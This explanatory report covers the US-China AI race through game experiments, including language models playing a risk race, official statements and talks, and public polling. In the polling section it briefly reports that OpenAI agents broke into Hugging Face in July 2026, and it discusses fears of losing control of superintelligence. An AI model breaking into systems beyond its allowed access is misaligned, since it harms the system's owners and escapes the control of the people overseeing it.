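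Looking for other explanations, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the analysis that supports it most strongly, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves tended to choose it less often when behind. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory and say that the results do not establish what caused the choices.

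### Only the winner can lose

The setback in this game falls only on the winner, or on tied winners. A player who finishes behind keeps all their points, however often they chose Unsafe. The game therefore tests how people gamble for a prize, not how they act when a catastrophe would be shared. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that it covers private risk and not collective risk.

This changes the best strategy. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties and gets 6.8 points on average. A player who chooses Safe once and then always Unsafe finishes half a step behind and gets 16.6 points at no risk. Coming second protects a player in this game, but it would not protect a company or country if an AI system escaped control.

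An experiment on a shared catastrophe would have to take the loser's money as well as the winner's. Players would then have a reason to care whether their opponent was careful, which they don't have in this game. People who copied an Unsafe opponent were trying to keep up or retaliate, or perhaps had concluded that Unsafe was the normal way to play.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the first experiment. Each model supplied 60 players, spread across the three levels of risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds for six of the models. The seventh, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

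| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly Safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but half of its sequences fitted none of the eleven patterns.

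Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also chose Safe nearly always at 60%. This policy is extreme but not necessarily bad, since these are the better choices for the pair in the table of points above. However, the model played against a copy of itself, which tends to make the same choices, so this is weak evidence about how it would play against a different opponent.

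Telling a model to act as the most risk-seeking of six characters instead of the most cautious raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.015). The two results are not directly comparable, because the models were following an instruction and the people were expressing a preference.

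It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions that asked it to update the state of the game after a move. A high rate of Unsafe choices by another model might likewise reflect poor arithmetic as much as a willingness to gamble.

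### From students to governments

The prize in the race was worth £2, and the students in Magdeburg could lose at most €20. People may also be careless with money that a researcher has just given them. The experiments cannot show how a head of government would weigh the deaths of millions of people, but they can show how people respond to a change in the rules. Because Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the different versions at random, the uncertain threshold very probably caused cooperation to collapse, rather than differences between the students.

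This is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, since eight successes in ten groups of students do not mean that governments would succeed 80% of the time. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Milinski is convinced that the collective-risk game captures the basic interaction at a climate conference, though a real conference is much more complex.

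Most of these games were also short. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's first experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that had failed might learn to reach the target if they played again. AI companies and governments could learn from accidents that fall short of a catastrophe, but they could also conclude from a run of successes that cutting corners is safe. After a large enough AI catastrophe, nobody would be able to use the lesson, whereas students who fail can play again with another €40.

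In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments recognised the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C, then offered voluntary cuts that almost guaranteed they would miss it. Barrett and Dannenberg's student groups did much the same when the threshold was uncertain, proposing high targets and contributing far less. The comparison makes their explanation more plausible, but governments may also have offered too little because cuts were expensive and much of the benefit would go to other countries and later generations. An AI catastrophe could harm the leaders who caused it, which would give them a more direct reason to prevent it.

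## What officials, experts and companies say about the AI race

A government has to work out its rival's payoffs from what the rival's leaders say and do, whereas experimenters can set the payoffs of a game. American leaders mostly talk about winning at AI, and Chinese leaders mostly talk about cooperating on it. Both have also done things that don't fit what they say.

### Winning, in Washington

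In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, a plan of more than 90 federal actions meant to put the United States ahead in AI for good. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, objects to the title. He points out that the space race had milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, so everybody could see who got there first. AI improves continuously, and researchers don't agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage could reply that the race ends when one country dominates all its rivals, even if nobody can say exactly when that happens.

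American politicians often use the race as an argument against regulation. President Trump long insisted that rules would hold back American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument at a 2025 hearing on AI. The argument works against a rule that slows only American companies, but not against one that hardly slows anyone or one that both countries follow, which could leave the gap between them unchanged.

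Some members of Congress want a pause instead. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Trump's objection to a pause applies only if the United States pauses without China.

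### Cooperation, in Beijing

In 2017 China's government also announced that it wanted the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In public, however, Chinese officials now talk more about governing AI with other countries. Three days after the American plan came out, China published its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which called for international cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation to promote it.

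Chinese officials used the same language in 2026. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that China and the United States should cooperate more on science and AI and resist the tendency to turn everything into a security issue, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's national broadcaster, VOV. Six days later, President Xi Jinping told Trump that they should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

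In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) makes three complaints about race language. It hides how far AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders. It makes speed the priority, so sharing information about risks becomes politically awkward. It also leads each government to see the other's precautions as aggression.

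The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because dependence across borders lets both countries gain from trade but also lets each hurt the other. American chip restrictions matter because China still wants foreign chips. The other two complaints fit the models of racing better, since a country that mistakes caution for hostility underestimates the chance that its rival would pause.

China would have reason to talk this way whatever its intentions, because it trails in chips and would benefit if the United States stopped treating them as a security matter. American officials who want money for data centres and fewer rules at home also have reason to talk about a race.

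### The dangers of race rhetoric

The best-known criticism of race language is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of having one and of somebody winning it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm by itself, because people who think they are in a race have little patience for the slow, open discussion that a powerful technology needs. If the talk helps start a real race, developers may cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict between states rises. If someone wins, the group that holds the technology may gain power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI development as a shared priority for the global good.

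The last danger could arise even if nobody mentioned a race, because a country could still gain such power. The middle one depends on whether talk changes what governments do. Experiments that varied the names of games suggest that it can, but mainly when players want to cooperate and are unsure of each other.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the effect might work between states. The leading American AI companies used to present AI as a benefit to all humanity. From about 2022, Werner writes, they and their investors increasingly described it as a contest with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that a Chinese lead would mean new ways of spying and new cyberweapons. Officials in Beijing can also read these warnings, which are addressed to Washington. A Chinese leader who believed that the loser would be permanently at the winner's mercy would have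 good reason to catch up, or to stop everyone by cutting off the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. American officials would then cite China's reaction as proof that the warnings were right.

However, the Chinese reactions that Werner lists mostly followed American actions. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in advanced chips, after the United States had restricted exports of chips. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. That was the third such fund in a decade, so China's drive to make its own chips began well before AI companies changed their message. Talk of a decisive contest may still matter indirectly, because it makes export controls easier to justify.

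### Was there a race before anyone declared one?

Defenders of race language reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. China announced its goal of leading in AI before most of the speeches that critics complain about, and both Democratic and Republican presidents have restricted China's access to chips. They add that a government that stopped saying "race" might be slower to prepare for the rivalry.

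Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage, and she thinks it would be reasonable for companies to raise the alarm if China were fully committed and Washington were falling behind. She doubted that this was the case in August 2024, when public benchmarks suggested that Chinese developers were about a year behind.

Being behind is poor evidence that a country is not racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind sometimes races while the leader pauses. How the Chinese government used its resources is better evidence, and on that basis Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race as late as mid-2025.

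The two sides are partly talking about different contests. The United States and China were clearly competing over chips, trade and influence before anyone spoke of a race to superintelligence. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build a superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. People who call both contests a "race" can use evidence of the first to support claims about the second.

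### How threatening American experts find China

Many commentators say Americans now agree that China is a threat. Lin and Ralston (2026) tested this in *The Elusive Consensus* with a December 2022 survey of 1,270 foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were academics, think-tank researchers and policymakers who had held senior posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

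The survey was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, rather than AI. Respondents rated how much the Initiative threatened American interests on a scale from 0 to 6. Academics, think-tank researchers and the public gave answers that were close to neutral on average. Policymakers rated the threat between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than the other groups did.

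Policymakers also disagreed along party lines. Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. The party gap among policymakers was about as large as the gap between policymakers and everyone else. Think-tank researchers who called themselves security experts scored about half a point higher than their colleagues, while experts on East Asia scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Training may explain the differences among experts, as Lin and Ralston think, or people who already worry about China may be more likely to go into security.

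To find out what might reassure Americans, Lin and Ralston had respondents read that Wang Yi had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three reasons:

| Reason given by Wang | Who reacted | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | Think-tank researchers | −0.50 |
| The initiative is "non-zero-sum" and the United States could benefit too | Republican, security and East Asia experts | About −0.53 |
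| The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism is hypocritical | Policymakers and the public | About +0.23 |

The second message, which directly claims that the rivalry is not zero-sum, reassured security experts, who were among the most suspicious. The appeal to fairness backfired. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who don't see China as an equal may hear a request for equal treatment as a request for more than China is due. In Shenzhen, Xi himself described the new relationship between the countries as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

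None of the messages reassured policymakers as a group, but those sampled had served in earlier administrations, and policymakers now in office may think differently. The reassuring effects are less certain than the differences between groups, because Lin and Ralston compared three messages across many overlapping groups, and some of the results may be due to chance. The change was also modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale. Respondents had only the minister's word that China was waiving any debts. People might be more suspicious of a government announcement about AI than one about railways, because software is easier to hide.

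Lin and Ralston recommend more open argument about China, partly because officials tend to be too sure of themselves. They cite research by Jeffrey Friedman on national security officials, in which statements that participants thought 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Overconfidence of this kind could change a decision about AI. In the earlier race model, with a 25% risk of catastrophe, a country should pause if it is more than 33% sure that its rival will pause. An official who is 90% sure that the rival will race should therefore race too. If such judgments come true only 58% of the time, the chance that the rival will pause is really 42%, and the country should pause. (Friedman's figure covers many kinds of judgment, so it may not carry over to this one.)

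### Companies that race and ask for restraint

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. He has also argued for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. These positions are consistent if the goal is for the leading American companies to slow down without letting China catch up. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety.

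In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can settle on a safe pace once the one behind has caught up. Export controls aim to prevent China from catching up, so China has less to gain from a slowdown combined with them, even if it takes the danger seriously. Amodei's proposal is therefore a better basis for an agreement between American companies than between the United States and China.

The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed that same month, was less demanding because it was voluntary and set no limit on speed.

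Other executives have issued warnings while their companies continue to compete. In an essay on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" that people could stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reported. He urged researchers to leave what he called the default path. Ansari cited his essay when she called for a ban.

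Werner writes that companies might talk up the contest with China to avoid unwanted rules, gain an advantage over domestic competitors or profit from government contracts. She also thinks some executives, including Amodei and Altman, sincerely believe that the winner will take everything. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that calls for common rules can have mixed motives too. A company would therefore reveal more about its motives if it gave something up without waiting for its rivals.

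### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

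Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

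When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their officials had already set the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of the guardrails. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by the newspaper, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

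### Which promises rivals can keep

Xiao points out that when an AI system fails, outsiders may be unable to tell the failure from an attack, and may have little time to decide. Even rivals who want to beat each other can both want to avoid a war over a software fault, which gives them a shared reason to use the incident channel. A government that had launched an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the channel will work better if each side can support its explanation with evidence.

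Xiao would add joint exercises on system failures and talks about terminology, and thinks such small steps can build enough trust to manage risks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He thinks both governments may prefer to start with farm goods, which are easier to agree on than AI or chips, and use the results to build trust.

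A promise about military AI is harder to keep. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said this had "nothing to do with competition". But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If speed wins battles, a country that keeps humans in charge is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not, and neither can easily inspect the other's command software. Liao also warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations, so a human could be involved without really deciding.

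VOA reported that neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control of AI.

The chip dispute is closer to zero-sum because American policy aims to preserve the size of the country's lead over China. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. But officials disagree about which chip policy would preserve the lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only older chips, and conceded that China would otherwise make its own.

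### How much a statement can prove

A friendly government and a hostile one may both call for cooperation, so the call is weak evidence of friendliness. Suppose North thinks South is 70% likely to be friendly. In the earlier stag hunt, North should cooperate only if that probability is above 75%. Suppose also that a friendly South would certainly make a cooperative speech, and a hostile South would do so 90% of the time. After hearing the speech, North should raise its estimate only to 72%, which is still too low for it to cooperate.

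Suppose South can take a step that would hurt a hostile country much more than a friendly one, such as letting inspectors into its largest data centres. If a friendly South would take it 80% of the time and a hostile South 20%, the step raises North's estimate that South is friendly to 90%, and North should cooperate. If South could have taken the step and did not, the estimate falls to 37%.

Trump's remark about winning is also weak evidence, because he gave up nothing by making it and many American voters and companies like to hear it. The chip restrictions are better evidence, since they reduce American companies' sales. They show that the administration values a lead, but a country in a stag hunt may also want a lead as a precaution against a rival it does not trust, so the restrictions don't settle whether the United States would turn down a mutual pause that it could verify. Guardrails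 that limited what American companies could build would be stronger evidence of a willingness to cooperate than the announcement of 20 November, because the United States would be giving something up.

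## What the public says about racing and cooperating

In polls, most Americans say it matters that the United States leads in AI, but most also say they would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. People who favour racing tend to quote the answers about leadership, while people who favour restraint quote those about safety.

### How much Americans want to lead

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. In its report, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

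RAND had asked a similar question of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, and its result looks much stronger. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public shares the Trump administration's view that AI is a contest the country must win.

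Most of the difference between the polls comes from the cutoff for counting leadership as important. About 44% of RAND's respondents gave it a 9 or a 10, close to Pew's 43%, and 77% of Pew's respondents thought it at least somewhat important, close to RAND's 72%. The polls are a year apart and use different scales, so the match may be partly luck, but they give no reason to think that the public changed its mind between them. Neither poll supports the phrase "must win", because respondents could say that leadership matters without giving up anything else. Someone who gave it a 10 might also give a 10 to safety, jobs or peace with China.

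Views on the importance of leading in AI vary by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats (counting people who lean towards each party) called it extremely or very important. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Many people who want their country to lead do not think it is leading now. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% thought they were about equal. The remaining third were not sure.

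A person can want to be first without thinking that a rival's progress does any harm, so these polls do not establish that Americans see AI as zero-sum. RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many Americans want to lead because AI is promising, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from people's general view of China. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, and nobody asked the respondents for their reasons. Pollsters could test for zero-sum thinking directly by asking whether Americans lose when Chinese AI improves and whether Chinese people lose when American AI improves. Both questions are needed because Roberts and Davidai found that people often believe only one of these is true.

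### Leading or being careful

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety rules and faster development. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.

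Gallup's question did not mention China, but a Fox News poll of registered voters did, as Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The polling company Change Research went further and told voters that stricter rules might give China the lead. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026, and a majority still chose the stricter rules, Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

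| Poll | The case for speed, or the cost of caution, in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | AI develops more slowly | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Change Research, March 2025 | American companies become less competitive globally | A majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid progress keeps the country ahead of rivals like China | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
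| Change Research, April 2026 | China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |

Caution was the more popular choice in every poll, whatever drawback the question mentioned. In the April poll, more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them, even though the question warned about China. The polls differ in their dates, samples and other wording, so the table cannot show how much the mention of China reduced support for caution.

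The same people often want both leadership and rules. In Gallup's survey, 79% said that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% preferred keeping the rules. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 59% of adults must have given both answers. Such a person might rank four outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. The United States leads, with strict safety rules.
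2. China leads, and the United States has strict safety rules.
3. The United States leads, without strict rules.
4. China leads, and the United States has no strict rules either.

This person prefers an American lead to a Chinese one whenever the rules are the same, so leadership matters to them. They also prefer the second outcome to the third, so they would give up the lead to get the rules. A poll about leadership and a poll about the trade-off would both describe them correctly.

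The ranking conflicts with the race model described earlier, in which a country that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. Someone who accepts strict rules even if China pulls ahead must think losing the race would be bearable, or that American rules would make Americans safer whatever China did. The second belief is reasonable for many of the harms people worry about. A rule against careless handling of personal data, for example, protects Americans even if no Chinese company follows it. The belief is harder to defend for an escaped superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous to Americans if it came from China.

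Respondents may also doubt that they would be giving anything up. Change Research's question treats the United States as the current leader, but only 12% of Pew's respondents thought it was ahead. Somebody who thinks China already leads would see no lead to lose. The polls therefore show that people prefer safety rules to the lead as they imagine it, and giving that up may be a smaller sacrifice than the one Aschenbrenner has in mind.

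### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that publishes polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives the most useful evidence on how wording affects answers, because the institute offered the same policy against different alternatives. One policy was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to a pause in the race models.

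| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Voters prefer a pause by 63% to 17% or reject one by 66% to 21%, depending on the alternative they are offered, so campaigners on either side could truthfully claim majority support. Most voters seem to want something between a ban and no regulation, and choose whichever option is nearer to it. The institute found the same pattern with a local ban on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them.

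The institute also tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% for testing the most capable models for risks to national security to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The eight versions describe different policies, so this range does not show the effect of wording alone. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to one of two questions that are identical except that only one mentions China. Liberman, Samuels and Ross tested the effect of a game's name in a similar way.

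The highest figures in the institute's poll come from agree-or-disagree statements. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. People did not have to give anything up to agree, and some tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of what voters would accept than people's choices between policies.

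### Who pays for the polls

A poll's sponsor can influence the result by choosing the answer options. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked 750 Republican voters which of two quotations was closer to their beliefs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to "make sure that things stay safe". Voters preferred Bessent's quotation by 71% to 12%. Few people would oppose keeping things safe, so the question measures the appeal of two slogans. A better question in the same poll described policies, and 71% preferred a legal requirement for independent security testing to voluntary tests or none.

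*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition wants stricter rules, and its poll compared how many people endorsed each goal rather than asking them to choose between the two. People who support guardrails may still be unwilling to give up America's lead to get them.

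However, polls from sponsors without this interest also found a preference for caution. The Special Competitive Studies Project might have welcomed a public that wanted speed, but it found the opposite, and Fox News got a similar result. So most Americans prefer caution when a pollster makes them choose, though the size of the majority depends on the options offered.

How a pollster finds respondents also matters. Pew drew on its standing panel and weighted the answers to represent all adults, whereas the AI Policy Institute used web panels that people join by choice. The institute found more concern about AI among voters aged 65 and over (73%) than among those under 35 (41%). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, using a randomly chosen panel, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Their poll asked about the speed of AI, while the institute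 asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, so either the question or the sample could explain the disagreement.

### After the summer of 2026

All the polls described so far, except the one by the Associated Press and NORC, predate July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, when the incident had been in the news for weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the general preference was to slow it down. But most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

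The United States can slow down and still improve its AI faster than China if it starts out much faster. If American AI improves by 10 points a year and Chinese AI by 7, the United States can slow to 8 and remain faster. If both improve by 10, it can slow down and remain faster only if China slows down more. People who want the United States to slow down but stay faster are in effect asking for a large American lead in speed or for Chinese restraint. This is close to Amodei's position, and like his, it would give China little reason to agree.

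The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about human control, but competition mattered more to Republicans.

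One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, objected on moral grounds to the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Game theorists would describe this reasoning as the claim that racing is the best reply to racing.

Concern was already high before the summer's incidents. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addressed it. The incidents also did not clearly reduce the wish to compete, since the share who thought competing with China highly important in September was close to Pew's 43% for leadership in June. These are different questions, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

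### Cooperating with China

People who want safety rules at home may not also want an agreement with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 2,148 American adults between 18 and 30 July 2025. In its report *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), 53% preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier, and 44% preferred working to limit its power.

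Support for cooperation in general did not extend to technology. In the same survey, 58% called maintaining the American edge in high technology a very important goal, and 68% supported banning American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. But 62% also considered avoiding a military conflict very important. These goals are compatible in a mixed-motive game.

The average combines very different views in the two parties. Two thirds of Democrats preferred cooperation, compared with one third of Republicans, and the Democratic share had risen by 19 points in a year. The Council suggests that Democrats were partly reacting against Trump and his tariffs. If so, some of their support for cooperation could disappear under a Democratic president who took a hard line on China. Because public opinion can change this much in a year, it is a weak basis for an agreement meant to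 last for decades.

Most polling on AI itself covers cooperation with friendly countries. Gallup found that 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a few of its closest allies, and 14% alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. When the institute polled another 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, about two thirds put keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries ahead of faster innovation, and 21% put innovation first (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026).

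Voters who choose safety over speed may therefore also want to deny China the technology. Both answers put security ahead of rapid progress, but choosing safety restrains American companies, while denying the technology restrains a rival. Someone who gives both answers may support or oppose a treaty with China.

In principle, someone who would accept strict rules even if China took the lead should be more willing to accept them if China followed them too. If China broke the agreement, the United States would be no worse off than under the rules this person had already accepted. But agreements can have other drawbacks, such as inspections that reveal military secrets, and some voters may dislike any deal with Beijing. Some people who favour domestic rules may therefore oppose a treaty.

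A useful poll on an AI agreement would ask separately what people want and what they expect. It could ask whether they would like the US and China to both slow down if each could check on the other, and then how likely they think China would be to comply. An American who says no to the first question sees the race as deadlock or worse. One who says yes but expects China to cheat faces a stag hunt. Inspections might win over the second person but not the first. A poll with a single question about "an agreement with China" would count both as opponents.

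### Opinion in China

The Chicago Council and the Carter Center, an American foundation, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz et al., 2025) reports that 61% wanted their government to cooperate with the United States or limit American power as appropriate. Another 23% wanted mainly friendly cooperation, and 15% wanted mainly to limit American power.

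The gap between the 23% and the 53% of Americans who chose cooperation doesn't show that the Chinese are less cooperative. The Americans had to choose between cooperation and limiting China's power, while the Chinese could choose a mixture of the two. Many Americans would presumably have chosen a mixture if the Council had offered one.

Only 17% of the Chinese respondents regarded the United States as a friend, but 71% thought that trade with it strengthened China's national security. They evidently did not think that trade with a rival had to be zero-sum. On 12 May, the two governments announced a truce in their trade war. Support for friendly cooperation was 18% among people interviewed before the announcement and 28% among those interviewed after it. People were not randomly assigned to early or late interviews, but the news probably caused a good part of the change. An AI agreement might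 likewise increase public support for itself.

Kafura and colleagues warn that polling in China is difficult because representative samples are hard to draw, the state controls much of what people read, and respondents may censor themselves. People who are unsure who is calling may choose the answer closest to official policy, and the balanced option in this survey sounds much like it. Other organisations have found similar patterns, which makes a chance result less likely, but self-censorship would affect their surveys too.

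The survey had no questions about AI, so it doesn't show whether Chinese people want their country to race. Respondents who thought China had the stronger economy were more likely to want to limit American power (25%, against 15% overall), and those who thought the American economy was stronger were more likely to want cooperation. If the same is true of AI, Chinese support for an agreement could weaken as Chinese companies catch up.

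### Votes and policy

Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters, did not rank AI among those issues. Some may think that extinction is far off, or that voting cannot prevent it. Others may have given the pollster a dramatic answer that they don't quite believe.

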